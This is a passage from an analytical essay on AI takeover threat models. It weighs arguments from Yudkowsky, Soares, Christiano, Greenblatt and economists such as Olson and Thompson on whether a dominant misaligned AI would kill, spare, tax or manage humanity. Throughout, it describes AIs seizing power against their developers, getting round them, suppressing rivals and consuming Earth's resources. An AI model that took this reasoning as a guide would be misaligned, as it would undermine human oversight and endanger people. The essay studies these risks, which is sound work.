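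The weak point is the assumption that the hundred goals are independent. One training process would have produced them all, and if it tended to produce goals with limits, all hundred might have them. The same reasoning would make it more likely that one of the goals was for people to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares resist this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, doubting that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever concepts happened to appear in its training material.

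Commercial pressure is another reason to expect ambitious AIs. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He is probably right about the company. But if the escaped AI were dominant, it could stop the company from building another, and it would have a reason to do so if it wanted to keep its solar panel.

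Developers could also try to make an AI lazy by penalising it in training whenever it did more than a task required. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that this would produce only a "surface patch", which wouldn't hold as the AI grew smarter and modified itself. Penalties for side effects could fail in the same way. Nobody has trained a superintelligence, so the prediction is untested.

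*Can we just make it lazy?* also objects that a lazy AI might find it just as easy to build a hard-working one to do the job. This shows only that laziness wouldn't stop the AI from building one. An AI worried about rivals would have a good reason not to build a mind stronger than its own, so the same worry that makes people dangerous to it could also keep it lazy.

### Satisfied but still worried

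Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to do badly even if the limits held and the AI had everything it wanted. It might take a whole galaxy to satisfy the AI. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would begin on Earth, where the most direct way to get them would be to use up the planet's resources first. They compare people to chimpanzees, which are endangered because humans want land and wood, even though many humans care about chimpanzees and almost nobody wishes them harm.

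This is a good reply if the AI's limited goals are still enormous, but it has little force if one nuclear power station could meet them all. A large reactor supplies about a gigawatt of electricity, and people already use about 20,000 times that much energy without noticeably warming the planet through waste heat. An AI with such small needs would still have reason to guard against a rival system. If defending the power station meant building an army and a network of satellites, the AI's industry could grow large for reasons unrelated to its original goals.

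*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related point about AIs that humans still control. Redwood argues that an AI's unintended preferences are not intrinsically dangerous if they take few resources to satisfy, but become dangerous when the AI can best satisfy them by getting round its developers. A dominant AI has no developers to get round, but people who could build a rival might put it in a similar position.

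### An AI that does not care at all

Soares limits his claim to an AI that is "truly indifferent" to humanity and to sentient life in general. He gives horses as an example of how much a little affection matters. Their numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and he thinks the remaining ones exist because some people enjoy having them. An AI that liked having humans around more than anything else it could make from the same matter would not kill them.

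After Christiano and others objected, Soares replied in the comments that his point alone couldn't show that AI will probably kill everyone. That conclusion also needs an argument that AIs won't care about people at all, which he hadn't tried to give there. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, he and Yudkowsky still say the most likely outcome of rushing to build a smarter-than-human AI is that it would consume the Earth for resources. They add that their book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty.

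Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doubted that the result would be us. He suggested that people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, and that an AI preserving humanity in the same spirit might keep an improved copy instead of the original.

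## The view that slight care for humans would be enough

An AI that gives human lives no weight would kill everyone for a trillionth more resources, but Christiano saw hope in how small that gain is. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that if an AI gains so little by killing people, even a tiny preference about them will matter more. The debate should then be about whether an AI would have such a preference.

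### How little care it would take

Let *f* be the fraction of its eventual resources that the AI loses by sparing people, *V* the value it places on having all those resources, and *H* the value it places on people surviving. If the value it loses is proportional to the resources it gives up, it spares people when

*H* > *fV*.

Christiano guessed that *f* lies between a billionth and a trillionth. If *f* is a billionth, people would live even if the AI valued their survival only slightly more than a billionth as much as everything else it could have.

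A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano thought most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods that hardly anyone still believes in. He saw no reason to expect AIs to be more single-minded. Training is a messy way of forming preferences, and there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it. He could see the chance of such care falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

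Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it with human values. That may be true if engineers have to instill the care deliberately, but Christiano expects it to arise by accident. Human kindness to other species is one precedent. Evolution didn't have that kindness as a goal, yet many people will go a little out of their way to help an animal.

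A single precedent is weak evidence, and AI training differs from evolution in a way that could matter. Evolution shaped human feelings when our ancestors were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI after it becomes clever. If kindness lowered the AI's scores, that further training could remove it. Soares also gives little weight to the apparent kindness of present language models, because a system can predict what a caring person would write without caring itself.

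Another commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, a kind of care that comes closer to leaving people alone. This respect would make the AI reluctant to interfere with any beings that already existed, whether humans or a planet of octopus people, but it wouldn't make the AI want to create humans if there were none.

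Sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources that even a slight preference against doing so could decide the outcome. Christiano wrote of tiny preferences "one way or the other", and an AI might slightly dislike humans, or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. It could then kill everyone even if it would give up only a trillionth of its resources to satisfy that preference.

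### Greenblatt's estimates

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He considered what would happen to people if AIs seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He counted people as dead if an AI rewired their brains into those of very different people, or replaced them with digital copies against their wishes. He defined extinction as the takeover leaving no humans alive within 300 years.

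He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the rapid growth of the AI's factories and energy use by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to accept the delay, and a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives a 68% chance that the AI would accept the delay, which he rounds to 70%.

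He then raises this to about 75%, partly because some AIs might care much more than slightly and partly because some might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. His other estimates cover deaths during the takeover itself and AIs that actively want people dead.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
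| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| An AI that wants to kill people, or to do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

The last figure combines a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance that humanity survives, in which case he expects about 35% of people to die.

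Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject, and his most important estimate, the 85% chance that an AI would be motivated to keep people alive, has the least support. He lists possible reasons for this motivation but ran out of time to discuss them. Some don't depend on kindness, such as the possibility that somebody else would reward the AI for sparing us. In later discussion he put the chance that an AI would be kind enough by itself at roughly 50%, or somewhat better. Using 50% instead of 85% lowers his 68% to 40%. A reader who commented on the notes gave at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would care for any reason, which would lower the result to about 10%.

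The 20% covers several ways for slight care to fail. An impatient AI might be unwilling to wait even a month. Suppose it has an annual discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a gain next year counts for 95% as much as the same gain now. By waiting a month, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it hoped for, which is more than four million times a billionth. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also be less interested in taking over, but that wouldn't help people if it took over anyway.

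An industrial race between AIs could have a similar effect. An AI might also care slightly about humans but never act on it. People and organisations are bad at attending to very minor priorities that are unrelated to the rest of what they do, even when these would take very little effort. For example, most people would prefer that a spider in the bath survived, but many spiders are still washed down the drain.

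A critic who revisited the estimates in 2026 thought the death toll from a takeover would be much closer to all or nothing, and put the average share of people killed at about 89%. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, power grids and supply chains keep deaths low while they work, but deaths rise sharply when they fail. Plane crashes show a similar pattern, since about half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share.

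The argument about fighting back is a good one while an AI is taking power. It is weaker once the AI is dominant, because it can then stop any attack and has little need to exterminate the attackers. For the same reason, Greenblatt's figures for the takeover don't apply to a dominant AI, and the figures for industrial expansion matter more. The point about hospitals and power grids still applies, because eight billion people can't live without them. An AI that cared only enough not to kill anyone directly could still let most of humanity die.

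The critic also objected that present AI systems tend to go wrong because they are confused or slip into a malicious persona, and hardly ever through cold calculation. If a dominant AI were like that, working out how many galaxies a month's delay would lose it would be a poor way to predict its behavior.

### What a slight preference buys

The argument so far treats slight care as a willingness to give up a small share of whatever one has. But an AI could also care slightly by valuing people only a little compared with the other things it could have. Someone who likes stamps a hundred times as much as coins spends all his money on stamps, rather than setting aside one per cent for coins.

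Suppose the AI values each human life at 1 and each star at 1,000, because of what it could build with the star's energy and matter. Eight billion people are then worth 8 billion to it, the same as 8 million stars. A reader of Greenblatt's notes used very similar numbers to describe an AI that would spare people, since 8 billion is far more than the Solar System is worth to it. That conclusion would be right if the AI had to give up only the Solar System to spare people.

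The AI would lose much more from the delay. Starting from Earth, it could ever reach 10²¹ stars, as a round figure, or ten billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each. If the delay loses it a billionth of those stars, that is a trillion stars, 125,000 times as many as this AI would give up for humanity. Even a trillionth is a billion stars, still 125 times as many as it would give up. The star count could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, because it depends on how fast the AI's probes travel and how large a typical galaxy is. But losing a billionth would still be more than the AI would accept unless it can reach fewer than about 80,000 galaxies.

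The same calculation can be done in terms of time. If the expansion of the universe carries those 10²¹ stars out of reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, the AI loses a hundred billion stars for every year of delay, or about 3,200 a second. It would accept a delay of at most 42 minutes for humanity's sake. To accept a month, it would have to value each person about as much as a whole star. One star is a tiny fraction of the total, but it is a thousand times the value this AI places on a person.

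Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of care that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of all available resources, and that he finds this kind natural. He thinks even people with fairly utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He is probably right about people, but whether an AI would be like them in this respect depends on how its preferences work. His 85% has to account for that uncertainty as well as the chance that the AI has any kind feelings at all.

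One thing that would make it more like them is diminishing returns, where each further star is worth less to the AI than the one before. Suppose the first star is still worth 1,000 and each life is still worth 1, but the value of the next star falls as the AI acquires more of them. Giving up a trillion of its 10²¹ stars then costs the following:

| Value of one more star when the AI has *n* | Cost of giving up a trillion stars | Value of 8 billion people | Result |
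|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, however many it has | 1,000,000,000,000,000 | 8,000,000,000 | People die |
| 1,000/√*n* | about 32,000 | 8,000,000,000 | People live |
| 1,000/*n* | 0.000001 | 8,000,000,000 | People live |

In the bottom row, the AI would give up a trillion stars to save one person. This AI hardly counts as caring only slightly, since it values all the stars together at about 49,000 lives. But the result would hold even if it valued the survival of all humanity only as much as it values one life here, because that would still be worth a million times more to it than the trillion stars.

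Diminishing returns help only if all the AI's large ambitions have them. If it also wants as many paperclips as possible, and values the last paperclip as much as the first, each additional star remains just as valuable to it. This condition is stricter than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a single unlimited goal is enough to make an AI want everything, because a goal can be unlimited and still have diminishing returns. In the bottom row, for example, the AI always wants another star but eventually wants it very little. One unlimited goal is enough to make an AI take the asteroids, but to make it kill people it slightly likes, that goal must also not have diminishing returns.

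Care could also work without weighing people against stars. If the AI's mind were something like a coalition, a small part that represented humans and controlled a billionth of the resources could use its share to secure the Earth for them. Some people give a tenth of their income to charity however rich they become, and an AI might likewise reserve a fixed share for humans. Respect for boundaries might also act as a rule, like the one that stops most people from murdering a relative, however large the inheritance. The number of stars would make no difference to an AI with such a rule, unless it began to question the rule because the stakes were so high.

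### Earth, shelters or copies

An AI that cared whether people survived might not care where they lived. Greenblatt warns that an AI with very little motivation to keep people alive could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as uploads, which are digital copies that think, and may feel, inside a computer.

Each of these takes fewer resources than the one before. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, that keeping people alive in shelters would take less than that, and that uploads might use a trillionth or less. The AI with values of 1 and 1,000 would provide uploads if they took less than about eight parts in a quadrillion of its resources, and it would provide nothing better.

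An AI may lose little more by sheltering humans than by uploading them, because most of the loss comes from the delay while machines collect everybody, which they would also have to do for scanning. Looking after people from then on would take very few resources by comparison. If the AI had already given up billions of stars by waiting, leaving one more for humans to live beside would add almost nothing to the loss. Guarding people would also add little. A commenter who sided with Christiano pointed out that even several superintelligent police for every human would not need much energy compared with the human's own body.

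People would not regard these outcomes as equivalent. Those living in shelters would have survived, but they would count as displaced on the scale of outcomes, and the AI would decide how much room they got and whether they could leave. Many people would regard being scanned and having their body destroyed as death. An AI might also make the copies and never run them, which would take even fewer resources and be hard to distinguish from killing everyone and keeping a record.

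So if an AI cared slightly about humans, that would be a much better reason to expect them to survive than to expect them to be left alone. Leaving them alone means keeping the Earth, which would require the AI to give up the most resources of these options. It would do that only if it cared about what people want as well as whether they exist, or if it cared enough not to mind giving up the extra resources.

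### An improved copy of humanity

Soares doubts that we would be the ones to benefit from an AI's slight care, however strong that care was. Training might leave an AI with a liking for something that humans happen to provide, such as friendly conversation or signs of contentment. While the AI was weak, it would get more of this by keeping people happy. Once dominant, it could use the same matter to build something that provided far more of it. The reader who gave 10–15% for the AI caring expected that if any concern for humans survived a takeover, it would nearly always lead to the AI creating crude simulated humans that constantly praised its work.

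Soares doesn't think an AI that builds such an imitation has spared us. If the AI liked the imitation twice as much, it would probably build twice as many. Christiano's argument that a tiny preference is enough therefore doesn't help here, because the problem is what the AI prefers rather than how strongly it prefers it.

The natural reply is that people often care about particular individuals, not only about the kind of thing they are. A woman who loves her forgetful grandfather wouldn't accept a replacement with a better memory. An AI that cared about humans in this way would protect the people who already exist and give weight to their objections. It could ask them whether they wanted to be improved.

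An AI that cared slightly about humans might still harm them by giving them what they asked for. A teenager with unlimited wishes could quickly ruin his life, and a civilisation might agree to one change after another until it had become something nobody would have chosen at the start. The AI could reduce this risk by doing less. Leaving people alone requires a much less exact idea of what is good for them than helping them does, although the AI would still have to know what harms them.

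It is hard to say how likely an AI is to care about individuals. People care about individual friends and relatives, but much less about individual trees, and a gardener who loves his garden will still replace a sickly rose with a better one. In response to Soares's example of redesigning nature, a commenter on his post insisted that he would keep some true wilderness in any share of the universe he received. If an AI's preferences were as mixed as humanity's, some part of it might similarly want to leave some humans as they are.

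An AI's slight care for humans might also not survive its own reflection. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to retain a wish to do something terrible to living humans, partly because on reflection it would probably come to want something less specific. But a wish to keep these particular eight billion people alive is specific too, and the same reflection could turn it into a general approval of intelligent life, which the AI could satisfy without keeping humans alive.

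### Payment by someone else

An AI that didn't care about people at all might still spare them if it expected someone else to reward it for doing so. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or at least for records of their brains. Soares accepts that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but this is very different from leaving people alone. A more elaborate version of the argument relies on acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict that the other would reciprocate.

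Matolcsi (2024) turned this into a definite offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposes that if humans ever build a superintelligence that serves them, they should run many convincing simulations of civilisations on the verge of building AI. When an AI takes over inside a simulation, the humans watch what it does and give it ten real planets if it passes their test. To pass, it has to prevent other dangerous AIs with as little interference as possible, and commit itself to leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that fails gets a server to run on at best. A real AI in its first days of power couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to meet the same conditions.

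Matolcsi reckons that the AI risks one planet to gain ten, which would make restraint worthwhile if it thought there was more than a one-in-eleven chance of being in such a simulation. This leaves out the delay from sparing the Earth. If the AI is delayed by a month and loses billions of stars as a result, ten planets are far too few to make up for it. But the humans making the offer would have a universe of their own and could offer more, and Matolcsi mentions using a billionth of humanity's future resources in this way. Unlike a fondness for humans, his offer specifically rewards leaving people in peace, since he would give ten planets for that and only two for digital copies.

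Soares's main objection, which Matolcsi quotes, is that there may be hardly anyone to make the payment. Suppose physics produces many branching histories, and humanity succeeds in only about one in 4 × 10²² of those that branch from the present, the odds of 75 coin tosses in a row coming up heads. The survivors could then offer everything they owned and still not buy one star for the humans in the other histories. Soares also expects the survivors to have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi replies that the odds were surely better 200 years ago, so plenty of histories branching from then should contain successful civilisations much like ours, and at least a few of their people would pay, as he intends to. The AI would have to estimate all this itself and could not check its answer before committing.

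## The view that self-interest would restrain the AI

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive for what it can get out of them. Some economists take this possibility seriously because human rulers have often faced a similar choice. A king who takes everything his peasants have gains in the short term but loses the taxes he could have collected later.

### Roving and settled bandits

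In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) puzzled over the warlords who ruled much of China in the 1920s. They taxed people heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. Yet most people ruled by one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits he fought.

In Olson's account, a roving bandit takes everything he finds because he will soon be somewhere else. People who expect such visits produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can come back every year. He gains by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to produce more. Olson calls the bandit's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest.

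Self-interest can even lead a ruler to spend money on his subjects. If he collects a third of all income, he gains a dollar whenever the country's income rises by three, so he profits from building roads and hiring police until the last dollar he spends adds only three dollars to that income. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk.

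Olson still expects the settled bandit to raise taxes to the level that brings in the most revenue, and to stop there only because higher taxes would discourage so much work that he would collect less. His restraint also depends on his expecting to stay. A ruler who cares only about the next year will seize anything worth more than a year's tax on it, and so becomes a roving bandit again.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that much of this theory treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. This is a good objection to the theory as history, but it may matter less for an AI. Stalin wanted things from his subjects besides revenue, while a disinterested AI would want from them only what helped with its other goals. Wilke, in *The Investment Theory of Wars*, also found that Olson's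 results hold only in certain circumstances once rulers can attack each other, but a dominant AI would have no equally strong rival to attack.

### Punishing the AI or fleeing from it

Thompson applies this reasoning to the kind of AI that Soares expects to kill everyone. This AI gives no weight to human welfare and aims to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson begins with a world where people still have some power over the AI, then weakens their position step by step.

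At first, people can punish the AI for stealing. If the AI wants zinc that people own, it would gain most by stealing the zinc and getting away with it, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and then losing the zinc along with its electricity or internet access. So it will buy the zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing it. But people will punish a theft only if the theft hurts them more than carrying out the punishment would, so the AI could get away with small thefts.

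Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory if the local AI takes too much. A patient AI would take less so that they don't, which produces what he calls a "market for theft". The option to leave protects things people can carry with them, such as skills, much better than it protects farmland, because people who flee an AI that wants their land leave the land behind.

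Neither form of protection would exist under a dominant AI.

### When taxing pays better than seizing

That leaves a single ruler and no way out, and here Thompson relies on Olson's encompassing interest. His model has four quantities:

- *S* is what the AI gets by seizing everything now.
- *T* is what it gets in each period, say a year, if it only taxes.
- *s* is what it gets in each later period if it has seized everything.
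- δ is its discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more patient the AI is.

An AI that taxes for ever gets *T* now, a further *T* next period that counts as δ*T*, and so on. The total is

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − δ).

An AI that seizes everything gets *S* at once and *s* in every later period, which comes to

*S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

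*T* ≥ *S*(1 − δ) + δ*s*,

which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains today by seizing instead of taxing. The left-hand side is how far its income drops after the seizure, discounted by one period.

Thompson gives no numbers, so these are only an illustration. Suppose the AI could seize 100 now or collect 30 a year in tax, and would get only 5 a year after a seizure because people who have lost everything produce little. The AI then taxes if 95δ is at least 70, which means a discount factor δ of at least about 0.74. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing 145. With a discount factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and seizing 105, so the AI seizes.

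Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough for self-interest to restrain it. It has no natural lifespan and can back itself up, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He therefore warns against designing AIs to care only about the near future. Some researchers favour this design because such AIs would have less reason to gather power. But if one became powerful anyway, it would behave like a roving bandit, taking all it could at once.

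But an AI that expects to live forever may still prefer its zinc now. If its factories could double every year, as Davidson and Hadshar think possible, a tonne of zinc today would be worth two tonnes next year. That is a discount factor of about 0.5, which in the example leads to seizure unless the human economy grew just as fast. The danger would be greatest early on, while the AI was growing quickly. Competition could also make the AI impatient.

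Thompson adds that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a hard limit on its share, because people who feel safe invest more and produce more that it can tax. Olson doubts that an autocrat can do this convincingly, since no judge can hold him to his word. An AI might make a more convincing promise than a king if it could rewrite itself to be unable to break it. But its subjects would still have to check its program to confirm this, which would be difficult because the AI would be far cleverer than they are.

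### Machines in place of people

All of this depends on *s* being smaller than *T*, so that the AI's income falls after a seizure. Thompson assumes it would fall, because ruined people have little reason or ability to produce. Income usually did fall for human bandits, who needed people to work the land, but an AI could use machines instead.

Thompson doesn't apply the model to a case where machines on the seized land would earn the AI more than taxing people. Suppose the AI can still seize 100 now or tax people at 30 a year, but the machines would bring in 60 a year after their own upkeep. The condition for taxing becomes 40δ ≥ 70, so δ would have to be at least 1.75, but it can't be more than 1. However patient the AI is, it does better by seizing the land, because it gets 100 instead of 30 in the first year and 60 instead of 30 in every year after that.

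The machines don't have to be that good. With *S* and *T* unchanged, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.82 to hold back if *s* is 15, and 0.93 if *s* is 25. If *s* reaches 30, which equals the tax, the AI never holds back.

A defender of Thompson could say that machines take time to build. The last column of this table shows the case where the AI gets 5 a year for the first 19 years after a seizure and 60 a year from then on.

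| Discount factor | Taxing for ever | Seizing, without machines | Seizing, with machines at once | Seizing, with machines after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | 160 | 105 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 640 | 212 |
| 0.98 | 1,500 | 345 | 3,040 | 2,181 |

If machines take 20 years to get running, an impatient AI seizes everything to get the first 100. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 taxes instead. A very patient AI seizes, because it cares most about the long period when the machines are running. Great patience therefore endangers people here, although patience protects them in Thompson's version.

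The AI in the middle row wouldn't tax for ever either. It could collect taxes while it built machines somewhere else, then take the land when they were ready. The figures are invented, and nobody knows how a superintelligence's machines would compare with human workers. But Thompson's "surprisingly weak conditions" must include that people remain worth more to the AI than whatever it could replace them with.

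Olson writes that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive couldn't find enough food beyond his own needs to make up for the trouble of guarding him. They also had little reason to subjugate another tribe. By analogy, an AI might leave people alone once their work was useless to it, but only if it didn't want the land and other resources they use.

### Comparative advantage

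Thompson argues in a footnote that human work would still have value. The AI may be better than people at everything, including making zinc, but its processing power might be better used for interstellar engineering or designing tiny machines. People have no such alternatives, so the AI does best to leave the zinc to them, which gives it something to tax.

This is an application of comparative advantage, an idea usually credited to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Yudkowsky had attacked its use as a defence against superintelligence a year earlier in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which begins with an example in which it holds. In Freedonia, ten hot dogs take six hours to make and fifteen buns take four. In Sylvania, either batch takes ten hours. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania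 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both countries gain, even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods.

Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Trading with Sylvania saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could save three hours by taking over Sylvania's wheat fields, it would gain more by driving the Sylvanians out, which is consistent with Ricardo's law. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded with the people living there, but those people's labour was not necessarily worth more than their land.

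Comparative advantage shows that there is nearly always some trade that leaves both sides better off than if they left each other alone. It doesn't show that the stronger side gains more from trade than from theft. Trade would save the Earth only if people could make more for the AI from the small share of sunlight that reaches Earth than the AI could make from it without them, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

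The AI could also build simple machines to make zinc, so the work need not drain its own thinking, contrary to the footnote's assumption. A smelter can run without a superintelligence, just as a dishwasher runs without the engineer who designed it. The AI would have to use some metal and energy for those machines, and human labour could be valuable while it had few of them, so Thompson's defence is most convincing for those early years.

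### Refusing to produce

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI with no long-term stake in people. It gets one chance to take from them, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. He adapts a model that the economist Peter Leeson developed to explain banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

People move first and produce only what they need to live on. The AI can then steal the little they have, ignore them and look for zinc elsewhere, or pay now for zinc that they will make later. It can't steal that zinc now because it doesn't exist yet. If the zinc is worth *E* to the AI, going elsewhere is worth *I*, and β is the discount factor for the wait, the AI pays in advance when β*E* ≥ *I*. For example, if the zinc is worth 40 and going elsewhere is worth 30, it pays if β is at least 0.75. If it is less patient, it leaves people to their subsistence farming.

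Refusing to produce more until the AI makes an offer gives people a bargaining position that doesn't depend on strength. But they can only withhold things they haven't made yet, and Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI to want land, sunlight and ore, which already exist. Billions of people would also have to keep refusing, and many of them would rather not live at subsistence while they wait for an offer. And a dominant AI could get people to work more cheaply by threatening them than by paying them in advance.

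### Bees, monkeys and wolves

A gentler version of the argument from self-interest comes from biology. People could probably exterminate honeybees, but they keep and protect the bees because they need them to pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among them, and the wolves have learned to leave the young monkeys alone, although they could easily eat them. Zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents.

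An AI might find humans useful in ways that neither has thought of yet. It could employ them to look for rare plants, train its robots or teach it about music. The only reason people don't employ ants may be that they can't explain the job to them. If they could, ants might do well at inspecting the insides of pipes. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other. An AI that had no use for people today might also keep them in case it found a use for them later.

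These cases show that a stronger species can have selfish reasons to tolerate a weaker one. But wolves can't breed a better monkey or build a machine to flush out rodents, whereas a superintelligence could look for substitutes for anything people did for it, and would have a reason to if the substitutes needed less land. The argument that it would keep people in case they prove useful later is harder to dismiss, since nobody can be certain of having thought of everything. But that is only a reason to keep some people, and a few thousand might be enough, just as a seed bank stores only a packet of each kind of wheat.

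### Taxed people are not left alone

If the economists are right that people would remain more valuable to the AI working than gone, the AI would need to monitor them closely. It would need to know what they produced, how much more they could produce, and how high a tax would make them stop working. It would also suppress their wars, since these would kill workers and reduce output. This is the third step on the scale of outcomes, "managed or taxed", and it is hard to see how an AI could manage people this way by intervening only occasionally.

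The AI could do all this and still be indifferent to humans. A dairy company may have no feelings about its cows, but it weighs them, vaccinates them and decides when they breed.

Thompson accepts much of this. He thinks the same reasoning would apply if the AI enslaved people, because a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education where they raised output. He says that self-interest would still protect people from "gratuitous cruelty". However, self-interest would also give the AI a reason to be cruel where cruelty raised output.

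An encompassing interest is also an interest in what people produce, so it protects some people less than others. A rancher looks after his herd partly by culling the cows that no longer give milk. Someone too old or too ill to work would be an expense to the AI. It might keep such people alive because their families would work badly otherwise, but only for the sake of the families' output. Even if the AI itself didn't change, after ruling well for a century it would lose its reason to continue if machines gradually improved until they earned it more than the tax did.

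### An AI that cannot trust its helpers

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) gave a selfish reason for an AI to show restraint even if people aren't useful to it. He starts from what other economists call a jungle economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI enters this economy with no power and wants to seize resources, but has to learn how.

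Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. If an AI built to make paperclips switched on such a helper, the helper would soon be the stronger of the two. It would want resources to become stronger still, and could take them from the paperclip AI. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem with the helper that people face with the paperclip AI. It foresees that it would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the helper on.

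The paperclip-making AI would still use research AIs, which can find better ways to make paperclips but can't seize anything. It would acquire everything through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that it could not make people worse off.

Gans argues that a superintelligence couldn't keep its helper in check just by giving it the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. The helper could never be sure it had collected enough, or that its maker wouldn't need it again, so it would keep gathering power and refuse to switch itself off. Gans is less sure about an AI that could improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. He can't settle whether that is possible, and if it is, the danger returns.

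The AI's ability to copy itself is also a problem for the argument. Gans's AI sees its helper as a threat because the two have different goals, but software can be copied exactly, and a copy would have the same goal of making paperclips. The only remaining risk would be that the copy's goals might change later. Thompson, who cites Gans, sets the issue aside by assuming that his AI can control any helpers.

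Gans's argument is mainly about how an AI becomes dominant, and an AI that is already dominant has the power that Gans's AI was afraid to create. It might still limit its growth out of the same fear. Factories around distant stars need something to run them, and an AI that didn't trust its helpers might prefer to stay small. That would benefit people, at least by keeping the planet cooler.

### Paying an AI to do less harm

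The arguments from taxation don't apply to an AI that wants nothing people have, a case Thompson discusses briefly in his conclusion. A self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, but its industry might still do great damage as a side effect, and he suggests that people could pay it to do less.

The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a factory gains $100 a day by dumping waste in a river, and the fishermen downstream lose $300. If they pay the factory $200 to stop, both sides are $100 better off. The bargain should happen without any law against dumping, as long as the terms aren't too hard to agree on and enforce. Thompson notes that larger harms give people more reason to find a way to pay.

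People would give nearly everything for a livable Earth, while Christiano guessed that the AI would lose less than a billionth of its resources by sparing them. In principle, a wide range of deals could therefore benefit both sides.

Humans would struggle to find anything to offer the AI in exchange for sunlight, however badly they needed it. This AI doesn't rely on human inputs, so it doesn't want zinc or labour from them, and money is worthless to it unless it wants something money can buy. Yudkowsky compares the plan to trade for sunlight with trying to get $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him a cookie. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. If the AI did want something from people, it could make it or take it.

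Even if the AI accepted payment, nobody could make it keep its side of the bargain. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more formal arrangement for a paperclip-making AI, in which a market mechanism stops production once stopping is worth more to everyone else than continuing is worth to the AI. This could restrain an AI that had to obey the mechanism, but a dominant AI would not have to.

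Payment could also give the AI a reason to threaten more harm than it would otherwise have caused. If people had once paid it to move a power station away from a city, it could announce plans for ten more near cities in order to be paid to move those too.

People might be able to offer not to build a rival system, which even a self-sufficient AI would value. But a dominant AI could stop them from building one anyway, so they would need to make the offer before the AI became dominant and find a way to hold it to the deal afterwards.

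## The view that restraint has to be built in

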